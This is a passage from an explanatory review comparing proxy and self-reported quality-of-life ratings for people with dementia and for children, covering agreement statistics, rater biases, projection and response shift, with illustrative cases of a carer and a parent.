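Most of this evidence comes from relatives. Only eight of the 96 studies in the review by Engel and colleagues used professionals alone, including care staff. When proxies gave their own opinion, the SMD was 0.556 for relatives and 0.446 for professionals, with overlapping confidence intervals. When proxies answered as the person would, the SMD was 0.228 for relatives and 0.232 for professionals, but the figure for professionals comes from eight comparisons and has a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.69. Relatives' own opinions may therefore differ somewhat more from self-reports than professionals'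 opinions do, but this is uncertain, partly because the two groups mostly rated different people.

Hussain and colleagues found the opposite for agreement on EQ-5D-5L utilities. The ICC was 0.35 between people with dementia and their relatives and 0.14 between residents and care staff. This doesn't show that relatives know people better, because everyone whom staff rated lived in a care home, while many of the people whom relatives rated lived at home and had milder dementia, and agreement tends to be higher when dementia is milder.

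The averages in the care home trial were much further apart than those in the German study. The average utility was 0.82 from residents' own answers, 0.52 from staff ratings and 0.33 from relatives' ratings. Because many residents' forms were incomplete and few relatives took part, the three averages cover different sets of residents, and the true gap for any one resident could be smaller or larger.

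Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, found four studies in which relatives and staff rated the same residents, with 1,290 participants in total. The average ratings were nearly the same, with a pooled effect size of 0.06 and a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.19. In three of the four studies, staff gave slightly higher ratings than relatives, but the differences were not significant. Despite the similar averages, relatives and staff did not always agree about individual residents. Of the three studies that reported how closely individual ratings matched, two found a significant correlation and the third found poor agreement, with an ICC below 0.4.

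A later and larger study, *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia in care homes*, collected 1,056 pairs of staff and relative ratings from 86 homes across England. The median DEMQOL-Proxy score was 104 from staff and 101 from relatives. This difference is highly statistically significant with so many pairs, but small on a scale that runs from 31 to 124. The correlation between staff and relative ratings was only 0.35. Using staff ratings instead of relatives' ratings would therefore barely change a home's average, but it might considerably change which residents had the lowest scores.

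Homecare nurses' ratings may match self-reports slightly better than relatives' ratings do. Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, surveyed 382 people with dementia aged 75 and over, 248 family carers and 124 homecare nurses. The nurses' ratings correlated 0.35 with the self-reports, and the relatives' ratings correlated 0.24. With samples of this size, this difference could easily be due to chance. The people with dementia also answered four questions about their mood and satisfaction, while the proxies filled in a different scale with six questions. The study can therefore compare how raters ranked people, but it can't show whether nurses or relatives rated too low.

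### When two proxies agree

A second proxy is an imperfect check on the first. A daughter and a care worker may give the same rating of a resident's wellbeing and still both differ from the resident's own rating.

In the care home trial that Hussain and colleagues reanalysed, relatives and staff rated residents' self-care, which covers washing and dressing, similarly to each other but much worse than residents did. The worst answer on the form made up 58% of relatives' answers and 53% of staff answers, but only 2% of residents' answers, and 67% of residents reported no problems. Relatives and staff may well have been right, since people in care homes usually need help with washing and dressing, but we can't infer from their agreement how residents would answer.

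On usual activities, residents reported no problems in 77% of their answers, staff in 63% and relatives in 20%. Staff came much closer to the residents here than on self-care. But someone who had only the proxies' answers might trust them more on self-care, because staff and relatives agreed with each other there and disagreed on usual activities.

A correlation between two proxies is just as hard to interpret. Suppose that relatives' ratings and staff ratings each correlate 0.6 with residents' own ratings, and have nothing else in common. The two proxy ratings would then correlate 0.36 with each other (0.6 × 0.6), which is almost exactly the figure from the 86 English homes. But they would also correlate 0.36 if both were unrelated to residents' own ratings and each correlated 0.6 with something else that both raters notice, such as how much help a resident needs at mealtimes. Telling these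 two explanations apart would require self-reports from the same residents.

Proxies may also get their information from each other. Suppose one of Ruth's care workers writes in her notes that Ruth refused lunch twice, and the AI agent includes this in its weekly summary to Helen. If the care worker and Helen then both rate Ruth's mood as low, their ratings agree, but both are based on the same two refused lunches.

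## The gap in childhood

Relatives and care staff usually rate the wellbeing of a person with dementia lower than the person does. With children, the direction of the gap apparently depends on the child's health. Parents of healthy children tend to rate their children's wellbeing higher than the children do, and parents of ill children lower. Galloway and Newman (2016), in *Is there a difference between child self-ratings and parent proxy-ratings*, describe this as the usual finding of earlier research, including Eiser and Morse's 2001 review and a 2008 follow-up.

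### Healthy and ill children

Both halves of the pattern appear in British data from the PedsQL. *Measurement properties of the UK-English version of the Pediatric Quality of Life Inventory* gives these average total scores:

| Group | Children | Parents | Children minus parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 83.9 | 84.6 | −0.7 |
| Asthma | 75.3 | 71.8 | 3.5 |
| Diabetes | 82.5 | 77.5 | 4.9 |
| Cancer | 75.7 | 71.0 | 4.7 |
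| Inflammatory bowel disease | 74.2 | 72.7 | 1.5 |

The gap among healthy children is tiny and may not be real, because 1,033 healthy children answered but only 665 parents did. The gaps for asthma, diabetes and cancer are larger. The difference between ill and healthy children is also larger in parents' ratings than in children's own. On average, parents rate children with cancer 13.7 points lower than healthy children, while the children's own ratings differ by 8.2 points.

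Children with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) also tend to rate their own wellbeing higher than their parents do. Galloway and Newman reviewed 13 studies with 967 pairs of parents and children. Of the 12 studies that gave total scores, eight found that the children's totals were significantly higher than their parents', and four found no significant difference. But the direction of the gap could change with the question. In a Canadian study of 58 pairs, children rated their behaviour 22.9 points higher than their parents did and their physical functioning 4.3 points lower.

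A diagnosis alone may not produce the gap. In a Norwegian study that Galloway and Newman include, 62 children with ADHD rated their lives higher than their parents did, but the ratings of 49 children with anxiety or depression did not differ significantly from their parents' ratings. With only 49 pairs in the second group, the study could easily have missed a modest gap.

The largest study of cerebral palsy here, *Determinants of Child-Parent Agreement in Quality-of-Life Reports* (White-Koning, Arnaud and colleagues, 2007), covered 500 children aged 8 to 12 in seven European countries. The children and their parents completed KIDSCREEN, a questionnaire that scores ten areas of life from 0 to 100. Ellert and colleagues cite the study as evidence that parents of chronically ill children give lower ratings than the children themselves. *Determinants of Life Quality in School-Age Children with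 Cerebral Palsy* (2007) supports this, and reports a parent-child correlation of 0.59 on physical wellbeing and 0.39 on psychosocial wellbeing. An Italian study, *Construct Validity and Internal Consistency of the Italian Version of the PedsQL*, found that parents of children with cerebral palsy gave lower ratings than their children did, while parents of healthy children gave higher ones. The gap for cerebral palsy was not significant on some topics, including pain, eating and speech.

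### Exceptions

Some parents of children with serious diagnoses rate their child's quality of life higher than the child does. In *Health-related quality of life in children with multiple endocrine neoplasia*, Zwerus, Verrijn Stuart and colleagues (2026) studied Dutch children with inherited syndromes that cause tumours, mainly in the glands that make hormones. In 68 parent-child pairs, parents' PedsQL scores were significantly higher on everything except emotional functioning. The median total score was 88 when teenagers rated themselves and 92 when their parents rated them.

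An obvious explanation is that most of these children were not ill yet. Of the 77 children in the whole study, 61 had no signs of disease, and the children's own ratings were similar to those of healthy Dutch children. Their parents may have rated them the way parents of healthy children do.

The results for the separate syndromes don't fit this explanation well. None of the children with MEN2A had signs of disease, though nearly all had had surgery, mostly to remove the thyroid as a precaution. Teenagers with MEN2A gave themselves a median total of 88, and their parents gave them 90. In MEN1, where 12 of 29 children already had signs of disease, the teenagers' median was 89 and their parents' was 95. If good health explained the parents' high ratings, the gap should be wider in MEN2A. But each group had only 17 teenagers, so the difference could be due to chance.

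In Nepal, Budha and Ghimire (2026) interviewed 105 children aged 8 to 18 who had all taken HIV drugs for more than two years, for *Health-related quality of life in children with HIV/AIDS*. The children's PedsQL totals averaged 68.8 and their parents' averaged 70.4, a result that good health can't explain. *Health-related quality of life in children and adolescents with congenital diaphragmatic hernia* also reports slightly higher ratings from parents, for children born with a hole in the diaphragm. So does *The role of parental health and distress in assessing children's health status*, for 364 children aged 4 to 12 who were about to have surgery in California.

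Findings can also differ between studies of the same disease. According to *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia*, a review of childhood cancer, parents consistently report more problems than their children do. But Ellert and colleagues cite two studies by Chang and Yeh in which parents of children with cancer rated quality of life higher than the children did.

Parents can also give lower ratings than their children do when the parent is the one with the diagnosis. In *Children of Parents with a Mental Illness*, parents rated every part of their children's lives except physical wellbeing lower than the children did. The child's health is therefore only a rough guide to whether a parent will rate higher or lower than the child, and it would be unsafe to use it to correct an individual parent's rating.

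### The German survey

Studies in hospitals and clinics leave out most children. The German survey of 2003 to 2006 drew its sample from the whole population, so it is a good test of how the ratings compare when most children are healthy. Parents described the health of 92% of the 11- to 17-year-olds as good or very good. Mothers filled in more than four-fifths of the parents' forms. The table shows the average KINDL-R scores of 6,388 parent-child pairs (slightly fewer for the separate parts of the questionnaire).

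| Part of life | Young people | Parents | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 72.6 | 74.3 | 0.49 |
| Physical wellbeing | 70.7 | 74.1 | 0.45 |
| Psychological wellbeing | 81.1 | 79.3 | 0.32 |
| Self-esteem | 58.4 | 67.4 | 0.23 |
| Family | 81.9 | 76.4 | 0.44 |
| Friends | 77.5 | 77.2 | 0.41 |
| School | 66.7 | 71.4 | 0.45 |

The parents' average total is higher, as the pattern predicts, but only three of the six parts follow it. Parents gave higher ratings on physical wellbeing, self-esteem and school, and lower ones on psychological wellbeing and family. (One sentence in the paper has parents mostly overestimating on family, which contradicts both its averages and its discussion.)

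Only 36.7% of pairs had total scores within half a standard deviation of each other, the cut-off for agreement. On self-esteem, 34.9% of pairs agreed, the parent's score was higher in 48.2%, and it was lower in 17.0%. Psychological wellbeing had the largest share of agreeing pairs, 51.8%, despite its low ICC. This is partly because a pair could differ by one step on one answer and still count as agreeing. The scale has four questions, so one step changes the score by 6.25 points, and the cut-off was about 7 points.

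Ellert and colleagues also used the survey to compare healthier and less healthy children within one sample, allowing for how high each child's own rating was. Parents who called their child's health moderate or worse had 2.8 times the odds of giving a total score well below the child's own, compared with parents who called it very good. The odds were 7.6 times as high if the parent's answers to another questionnaire suggested that the child had serious emotional or behavioural problems.

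The same parent supplied both pieces of information, so this may be weaker evidence than it looks that parents give lower ratings to ill children. A parent who takes a gloomy view might report poor health, behavioural problems and a low quality of life even if the child is doing fairly well. A questionnaire mainly about medicines, treatment and extra services is less open to this bias, though parents answered that too. The children it identified as having special health care needs had odds only 1.4 times as high.

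Parents' ratings barely reflected some of the differences in young people's self-ratings. Girls rated their self-esteem at 56.1 on average and boys at 60.6, but parents gave daughters 67.2 and sons 67.5. For friends, the average self-rating was 80.3 at ages 11 to 13 and 75.6 at ages 14 to 17, while the parents' averages were 76.9 and 77.4. Parents therefore rated friendships lower than the younger group did and higher than the older group did, mainly because self-ratings were lower in the older group. In the British PedsQL data, boys and girls also rated themselves differently, but the ratings from parents of boys and parents of girls did not differ significantly.

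### Younger and older children

Agreement was much worse in a British study of younger children. Cremeens, Eiser and Blades (2006), in *Factors influencing agreement between child self-report and parent proxy-reports*, interviewed healthy children aged five and a half to eight and a half at school and sent questionnaires home to their parents. In the 103 pairs, the ICC for the PedsQL total was 0.09, so a parent's score would hardly help predict the child's. The median score was 71.7 from the children and 80.4 from the parents.

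| Age | Children's median | Parents' median | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5½ to 6½ | 78.3 | 84.2 | 0.03 |
| 6½ to 7½ | 67.4 | 80.4 | 0.06 |
| 7½ to 8½ | 71.7 | 79.4 | 0.23 |

The parents may not be the main reason for the low ICCs. The children chose from three answers and their parents from five, so some mismatch was inevitable. The children's answers to the eight questions on physical health were also not very consistent with each other, and a parent can't closely match answers that are partly random. The interviews took place without parents, and *Parental presence is associated with parent–child agreement in quality of life assessment* reports a link between their presence and agreement at ages five to seven.

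Whether agreement improves with age depends on the statistic. The ICC was highest in the oldest British group, but the medians were closest in the youngest. In Germany, the ICC for the total score rose from 0.43 at ages 11 to 13 to 0.51 at ages 14 to 17, while the difference between parents' and children's average scores grew from 0.6 to 2.4 points. Parents of older children seem better at telling which children rate their lives highly, even though the parents' average rating is further from the children's.

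Danny is four, younger than any of these children. If the British results apply to him, his father will probably rate Danny's life higher than Danny would. The father's rating would also reveal very little about whether Danny feels better or worse off than other boys his age.

### Walking, pain and sadness

Parents and children agree best about things that other people can see. *Are We Agreed?* (Khanna, Khadka and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies of questionnaires that produce utilities, such as the EQ-5D, with 3,084 children and 3,300 proxies, mostly parents. Overall intraclass correlations could be pooled from only nine studies, nearly all of which used the Health Utilities Index, a questionnaire about abilities and symptoms. The pooled correlation was 0.49 (confidence interval 0.34 to 0.61). Results varied a great deal between studies (I² = 91%), and neither the children's ages nor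 the type of illness explained the variation.

For single topics, Khanna and colleagues pooled kappas. On the third version of the Health Utilities Index they were:

| Topic | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Vision | 0.78 |
| Use of the hands | 0.65 |
| Walking | 0.64 |
| Hearing | 0.50 |
| Pain | 0.36 |
| Speech | 0.30 |
| Emotion | 0.27 |
| Thinking and memory | 0.23 |

The result for speech is surprising, since any parent can hear how well a child talks. The other results fit what Eiser and Morse's review had found two decades earlier. *EQ-5D-Y-3L and EQ-5D-Y-5L proxy report* (Fitriana, Purba and colleagues, 2022) summarises that review as finding correlations that were usually above 0.50 for physical activity, functioning and symptoms, and below 0.30 for emotional and social life.

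Research on children's mental health has found similarly weak agreement. Achenbach, McConaughy and Howell (1987) pooled 119 studies of emotional and behavioural problems. The average correlation was 0.60 between informants in the same role, such as two parents, and 0.22 between young people and others who reported on them. De Los Reyes and colleagues (2015) pooled 341 later studies and found an average of 0.28 across different kinds of informant. Agreement was only slightly higher for visible problems such as aggression (0.30) than for problems such as anxiety and sadness (0.25).

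Agreement depends on the wording of the questions as well as the topic. In the German survey, agreement on physical wellbeing was no better than on school. Ellert and colleagues point out that the physical questions in KINDL-R are about whether the child felt ill, tired or strong, whereas most of those in the PedsQL are about visible activities such as walking, running and lifting.

Agreement on social life can also be low because parents give nearly identical answers, so their ratings can't distinguish one child from another. In Nepal, the ICC was 0.61 for physical functioning but only 0.19 for social functioning. On three of the five social questions, including the one about teasing, 104 of the 105 parents answered "almost never". They may have known little about their children's friendships, or they may have been giving the interviewer a safe answer.

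### Doctors, parents and children

Doctors and other professionals appear to agree with children about as well as parents do. The pooled ICCs from Khanna and colleagues are 0.47 for professionals and 0.49 for parents. But the confidence interval for professionals runs from 0.11 to 0.72, and the two groups did not always rate the same children.

A few studies asked a doctor, a parent and the child about the same child's health. In Australia, Morrow and colleagues did this with young people aged 12 to 18 who had long-term conditions such as cystic fibrosis, diabetes and cerebral palsy, in *A comparison of doctors', parents' and children's reports of health states* (2012). Khanna and colleagues list the kappas for agreement with the young people on the second version of the Health Utilities Index:

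| Topic | Parents | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Sight, hearing and speech | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Pain | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Emotion | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Thinking and learning | 0.29 | 0.07 |

Doctors matched the parents on mobility and did worse on everything else. But only 34 doctors took part, and the result for pain depends on the questionnaire. On the third version of the index, the same study found kappas for pain of 0.43 for parents and 0.36 for doctors, too close to show that parents judge pain better.

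The other studies in the review are just as mixed on pain. Among 28 British survivors of childhood brain tumours, the kappa for pain on the third version was 0.56 for parents and 0.14 for doctors. In a Canadian study of 15 such survivors, kappa was above 0.7 for both doctors and nurses on the second version. These groups are so small that one or two families could change the result.

The findings on emotion are more consistent. The kappas between doctors' and children's ratings were 0.14 in the British study and 0.13 in the Canadian one. In a larger study of childhood cancer survivors in Central America, the ICC for emotion was 0.10 between parents and children and zero between doctors and children. Doctors did much better than parents on self-care in that study, with an ICC of 0.75 compared with 0.42. A doctor may be a reasonable substitute for a parent in judging whether a child can wash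 and dress, but not in judging whether the child is sad.

### How childhood differs from dementia

People with dementia are all ill, so research on them has no group equivalent to healthy schoolchildren. Their proxies rate their wellbeing lower than they do themselves, as parents often do for children with asthma, diabetes or cancer. Parents of healthy children can instead give higher ratings than the children do. For self-esteem, the German parents' ratings were above their children's by about as much as proxies' ratings in dementia are below the person's when proxies give their own opinion.

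Someone reading Helen's questionnaire could reasonably guess that Ruth, if she could still answer, would rate her own life higher than Helen does. No guess about Danny is as safe. If he were like the German teenagers, his father would probably rate his self-esteem higher than Danny would, and his family life lower. If Danny developed asthma, his father's overall rating might drop below Danny's own.

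Parents also seem to rank children somewhat more accurately than proxies rank people with dementia. The pooled ICC is 0.49 in childhood and 0.30 in dementia, though the figures come from different questionnaires. The advantage does not seem to extend to pain, where kappa was 0.36 for children and 0.40 in the German study of people with dementia living at home. Agreement in that study was no higher on any other topic, including mobility, but children and their proxies agreed far better about walking than about pain.

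The two gaps also change differently over time. In dementia, the averages move further apart and agreement about individuals worsens as the illness advances. As children grow up, agreement about individuals seems to improve, even where the averages move apart. So Helen probably agreed more closely with Ruth seven years ago than she would now, whereas Danny's father may agree more closely with Danny at fifteen than at five.

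## What proxies see and what they bring to a rating

Suppose someone asks Helen how often Ruth felt lonely last week. Helen has to remember what she saw and heard, decide what it suggests about Ruth's feelings, compare that with her own idea of how Ruth's life should be, and choose an answer such as "sometimes" or "often". She can make a mistake at any step, and her mood may affect all of them.

### Watching and guessing

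Ng, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Carers’ interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking*, recorded 19 Australian carers thinking aloud as they rated someone with dementia. The carers answered the nine questions of the EQ-HWB-9, which cover health and wellbeing over the past seven days, and three extra questions. Most found it easy to rate walking, daily activities and concentration, because they could observe them. Tiredness and pain were also fairly easy to rate if the person talked about them.

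The carers judged feelings from indirect signs. They judged loneliness by whether the person had had plenty of company, asked for more of it, or didn't want the carer to leave. One carer judged whether her mother felt accepted partly by how the other women at her club treated her. But another pointed out that you can sit chatting with someone and still feel lonely. If Helen sees in the agent's weekly summary that care workers visited 14 times, she may conclude that Ruth wasn't lonely, but the count can't show how Ruth felt about the visits.

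Knowing the person well can help a proxy interpret their behaviour. One carer knew that a man with dementia burst into song when he was anxious, though a stranger would probably have taken the singing for cheerfulness.

All 19 carers answered from their own viewpoint, and nearly half also imagined what the person would say. Their use of their own viewpoint is not surprising, since they were asked for the answer they thought best described the person. Some carers knew what the person had said about a topic but still answered differently, most often on pain and on feeling in control. One woman with dementia had said that she could go on holiday and look after herself. Her carer disagreed and was probably right about the holiday, but the question was whether the woman felt in control of her life, and she apparently did.

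Some carers also treated the seven-day limit as approximate. One would have reported "some difficulty" for the past seven days but "a lot" if she went back nine, and she thought eight to ten days was close enough. Others had seen nothing relevant that week and used older events. The sample was small and was recruited through an online course about dementia, so these carers may have thought about the person's feelings more than most carers do.

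For *Examining the face validity of the EQ-HWB-9 in dementia* (2026), Buchholz, Engel and colleagues asked 73 carers in Germany which of the questionnaire's nine topics were suitable for describing their relative's health and wellbeing. The most common choices were daily activities (75%), concentration (71%) and mobility (69%). Only 40% chose loneliness, 38% sadness and 35% anxiety. Yet when interviewers asked which questions were difficult, only 11 of the 73 named loneliness, and most carers called the whole questionnaire easy. Carers may therefore be more confident about rating feelings than they should be.

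Agreement statistics also suggest that proxies judge abilities better than feelings. In *Do proxies reflect patients' health concerns about urinary incontinence and gait problems?*, the ICC between patients and proxies was 0.63 for physical health but only 0.29 for worry about falling. (The second figure rises to 0.40 when one patient's fiancé, whose answers were very different from the patient's, is excluded.) A proxy can see how someone walks, but a fear of falling may not show in their walk. *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes*, which used data from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older and disabled people, found no proxy bias for sight and hearing but a large bias on private matters that proxies can't observe.

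Mood is easier to rate when it affects behaviour. According to *Pictures versus words*, parents remember a child's crying, screaming or aggression better than sadness or worry, so a child who goes quiet when unhappy may get a better rating than one who shouts. Physical health is not always easier to rate than mood. Cremeens and colleagues studied British children aged five to eight and found that parent-child agreement (ICC) was 0.02 for physical health and 0.12 for psychosocial health. The children's inconsistent answers about physical health may partly explain the lower figure.

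### Compared with what?

A proxy who has seen a bad week still has to decide how bad it was. All the carers in the Australian study compared the past week with earlier behaviour, but some looked further back than others. Some looked for a change from the person's "new normal", so they could miss a slow decline. Some also considered how the person, before the dementia began, would have felt about their present life. This fits neither of the two standard proxy perspectives, which are the carer's own view and the view of the person as they are now.

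For *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia* (2019), Robertson, Cooper and colleagues interviewed 12 relatives and 12 staff from English care homes about why they had rated a resident's life as good or poor. Relatives tended to compare the resident with the person they used to know. A niece said that when she thought of what her uncle used to be, "he has no life at all". Relatives who had accepted the changes and thought about the present gave higher ratings. One daughter, for example, had never expected to see her mother dancing and singing with the carers.

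Staff often judged a resident's quality of life by the quality of the care, and one son complained that they were confusing the two. One nurse said she wanted to say that everyone in the home had an amazing life, because a poor rating made her wonder whether she or the home was doing something wrong. *Scalability and internal consistency of the German version*, a study of another dementia questionnaire, also raises the concern that staff, who are responsible for residents' wellbeing, may give the answers that look best.

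In the survey that accompanied these interviews, 28% of relatives called the resident's overall quality of life poor, compared with 11% of staff. Yet the two groups' median scores on the 31 questions of the DEMQOL-Proxy were only three points apart. This may be because those questions are about particular feelings and worries in the past week, while the overall question leaves each proxy to choose a standard.

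Staff may also compare residents with each other. Kinghorn and Afentou (2020), in *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, attribute this idea to Makai and colleagues, who suggested it to explain why staff and relatives disagreed in Dutch nursing homes. The idea is plausible but untested. Suppose a resident's wellbeing is 50, down from 80 ten years ago, and the average in her home is 40. A care worker could reasonably say that she is doing well and her daughter that she is doing badly, even if they have seen the same things.

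Kinghorn and Afentou's experiment shows how much ratings can vary when everyone has the same information. They gave 61 members of the public a short description of a fictional 68-year-old with dementia who lived alone and whose son visited. Their ratings of that person's wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 to 0.93. Some participants stuck to the facts in the description, while others tried to answer as the person would. Participants also adjusted their standards to the character. Achievement meant a career for a younger character, but it could mean still living independently for the person with dementia. Relatives know far more about the person they rate, so their ratings would probably vary less.

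A parent may compare a child's life with one the child never had. *Association of nutritional status and health-related quality of life in children*, a study of chronic kidney disease, suggests that parents judge a child's life by expectations from their own, a comparison the child would not necessarily make. A girl who has had hospital appointments since she was a baby may think of them as normal. *Health-related quality of life in patients with pediatric onset*, about children whose kidneys have failed, adds that parents may be grieving for the life they had expected. Neither paper tested its explanation, and in the first, children's and parents' scores did not differ significantly.

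### Projection or a shared life

Proxies might also rate someone else's life partly by how they feel about their own, which researchers call projection. Arons, Krabbe and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of life in dementia*, looked for it in 175 Dutch people with dementia and their carers. The carers rated their own health and the patient's on a scale from 0 to 100 at the start of the study, after six months and after a year. The correlations between the two ratings were 0.25, 0.43 and 0.20, all statistically significant. With EQ-5D values, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.13, and none was significant. A 0-to-100 rating leaves more room for the carer's feelings than the EQ-5D's more specific questions, such as whether the patient can walk.

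Arons and colleagues then tested which of the carers' own characteristics predicted their ratings of the patients. Carers who rated their own life as a whole one step higher on the QOL-AD (for example, "good" instead of "fair") rated the patient 5.8 points higher out of 100. Carers who rated their finances one step higher rated the patient 5.5 points lower. Arons and colleagues suggest that better-off carers may feel more shame about dementia and see a bigger contrast between the patient's life and their own. The finance result could also be a fluke, because they tested 15 characteristics against two outcomes. They would expect one or two significant results by chance, and they got five. Together, the carers' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings.

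Arons and colleagues conclude that carers project their own wellbeing onto patients, but the correlations they found could appear without projection. Spouses share a home, an income, grandchildren and bad nights, so their wellbeing is likely to rise and fall together. Suppose patients' and carers' true wellbeing correlate 0.4, and carers' ratings correlate 0.6 with patients' true wellbeing. The carers' ratings would then correlate 0.24 with their own wellbeing (0.4 × 0.6) without any projection. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare carers whose patients are doing equally well, but the study's models did not adjust for the patients' own ratings.

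Schiffczyk, Jonas and colleagues (2011), in *Gender-dependence of substituted judgment on quality of life in patients with dementia*, provide better evidence. They studied 194 German pairs who lived together, 93% of them couples. The carers filled in the QOL-AD about their own lives and again as they thought the patient would. The correlation between the two totals was 0.36, but it varied greatly by topic:

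| Topic | Correlation between carers' answers for themselves and for the patient |
|---|---|
| Marriage | 0.49 |
| Family | 0.48 |
| Friends | 0.48 |
| Money | 0.41 |
| Life as a whole | 0.25 |
| Fun | 0.22 |
| Living situation | 0.16 |
| Mood | 0.15 |
| Physical health | 0.14 |
| Household chores | 0.07 |
| Memory | about 0 |

The correlations are highest for things that couples share, such as their marriage, family and money. If carers were mainly projecting, their own mood should strongly affect how they rate the patient's mood, and it barely does. Shared circumstances therefore probably explain much of the overall correlation. The result for living situation fits this explanation less well, since these couples lived in the same homes. However, the same house may suit a carer and confuse someone with dementia.

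Carers may still project some of their own wellbeing onto the patient. Schiffczyk and colleagues adjusted for the patients' own answers about depression and the carers' reports of behaviour such as agitation. Each extra point in a carer's own quality of life still went with a 0.31-point higher rating of the patient, down from 0.39 before the adjustments. If all of that were projection, a carer whose quality of life improved by ten points would rate the patient about three points higher even if the patient hadn't changed. But some of the link could come from money, friends and family, which couples share and the adjustments didn't cover.

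The paper also concludes that female carers' ratings depend mainly on their own quality of life, and male carers' ratings on how depressed the patient is. Its own figures make this doubtful, because in the final models each extra point in the carer's own quality of life went with a rating 0.56 points higher among the 54 men but only 0.29 points higher among the 140 women.

Schiffczyk and colleagues reminded carers after every question to answer as the patient would. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* found that this instruction tends to narrow the average gap between self-ratings and proxy ratings, but the ratings Schiffczyk and colleagues collected were still related to the carers' own lives.

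Ratings of fictional people offer another test of projection, because a rater shares no circumstances with them. Kinghorn and Afentou found no correlation between participants' own wellbeing and their ratings of any of the fictional characters. This is only weak evidence against projection as a general habit, because they checked by looking at scatter plots, which could easily miss a correlation of 0.2 among about 60 people. People rating a stranger are also less likely than a tired spouse to let their own troubles affect the rating.

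### Burden and distress

In *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients*, which covered 137 German pairs of patients and carers, carers with more symptoms of depression rated the patient's quality of life worse (correlation 0.32). Depression might make carers see the patient's life too bleakly, or living with someone who is doing badly might make them depressed.

Carers who did better on a test of verbal fluency also gave lower ratings (correlation 0.21), which is harder to explain by low mood. The carers were about 70 on average, and the sharper ones may have noticed more of the patient's problems, which would make some of the lower ratings more accurate.

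Care staff show a similar pattern. In one study from the review by Robertson and colleagues, staff rated residents 10.5 points lower where staff were more distressed, but relatives' ratings were lower there too, by 4.6 points. If distress only changed how staff saw residents, the relatives' ratings should not have been lower. Residents were probably worse off in those places, perhaps because distressed staff give worse care, or because residents with severe problems are distressing to look after. Distress may also have affected staff's judgement, which could explain the further drop of about six points in their ratings, though the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. Other studies in the review link lower staff ratings to burnout and stress at work, but unless somebody else also rated the residents, they can't show whether staff judgement changed or residents were worse off.

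Relatives' own burdens may also affect their ratings. They gave lower ratings when they were paying towards the fees, which is little guide to how the resident's week went. Their ratings were also 6.2 points lower where researchers saw staff restraining residents. Staff ratings were 1.7 points lower there, which was not a significant drop. The relatives may have been reacting to something real that staff had come to regard as routine.

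Parents with better wellbeing also tend to rate their children's wellbeing higher. Lim, Kreider and colleagues (2019), in *HRQoL in Barth Syndrome*, studied 28 boys with a rare genetic disorder that weakens the heart and muscles. The parents' own quality of life correlated at 0.58 with their ratings of their sons, higher than any of the correlations for carers' total scores in dementia. However, the parents rated themselves on a questionnaire about how a child's illness affects the family, so more serious illness would tend to lower both scores. Lim and colleagues do not report how the parents' quality of life correlated with the boys' self-reports. Researchers did check this in the Alabama pain clinic, and found that parents with better mental health had children who rated themselves higher too, so distress had at most a modest effect on the parents' ratings.

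*Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia* lists parents' distress and the burden of care among the possible reasons parents report more problems than children with cancer do. It also mentions that parents and children observe different settings. For example, a mother who attends every round of her son's chemotherapy sees him at his worst, but may not see him laughing with friends at school.

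### When the proxy isn't sure

Proxies also have to fit their judgment to the answers on the form. One carer in the German interviews wondered what counts as "sometimes" and what counts as "only occasionally". Another worried that a low rating would reflect badly on her mother, but that a high one wouldn't be accurate. Proxies who can't decide may choose an answer near the middle, although the evidence for this in dementia is mixed.

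Suppose a proxy thinks that most people in her relative's position have a wellbeing of about 60. She doesn't fully trust what she has seen, so her rating falls halfway between 60 and the person's true wellbeing. She will rate someone at 20 as 40, and someone at 90 as 75. This is one way to get a constant of 30 and a b of 0.5 in the rating equation. Guessing this way is sensible when information is poor, because it avoids very large mistakes about most people. But it makes the people who are suffering most look much better off than they are, so they may not get help. It also halves any change, so if the person at 20 improves to 40, the rating only rises from 40 to 50.

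The middle answer on a form can also be far from the typical person's answer. On the five-level EQ-5D, the middle answer is "moderate problems", but in the German study of 174 pairs, about 70% of the answers from people with dementia were "no problems" or "slight problems". A carer who ticks the middle box whenever she is unsure will rate most of these people lower than they rate themselves, even if she isn't pessimistic about dementia.

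This can't explain the ratings of healthy children. Their own PedsQL scores are also well above the middle of the scale, yet their parents often rate them even higher. The people in Kinghorn and Afentou's experiment didn't avoid extreme answers, although they were rating fictional people from a few lines of text. It may be easier to call a fictional person's life terrible than to say the same about your own mother's.

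## What shapes a person's own rating

People who rate their own lives don't have to guess how they feel, but they can still make mistakes. They also judge their lives against a standard, which can change. A woman who used to walk for miles may come to count a day as good if she gets to the shops.

### Changing standards

Response shift is a change in what a person means by their answers. The person may start calling "good" what they used to call "fair" (recalibration), care more about family and less about work (reprioritisation), or change their idea of what makes a good life (reconceptualisation).

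Adapting to illness can involve response shift, but it can also make people feel better. A man who has to give up fishing may come to enjoy the radio just as much, and if he still rates his life as "good", he is right. Another man may feel worse than he did last year but still say "good" because he now compares himself with sicker men at his day centre. Both men would get the same score on a questionnaire. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative studies, found signs of recalibration in ten of them. Patients compared themselves with people in poorer health, real or imagined, and lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment.

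In *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)*, Ring, Höfer and colleagues (2005) tried to measure response shift in 117 people in Dublin and Belfast who had lost all their teeth. Each person named the five areas of life that mattered most to them, rated each area, and divided 100 points between the five according to importance. The weighted total, out of 100, averaged 75.0 before they received new dentures and 73.2 three months later, so the dentures seemed to have made no difference. The patients then looked back and rated their lives before the dentures again, and the average was 69.2. Compared with that figure, their quality of life had risen by a statistically significant 4.0 points.

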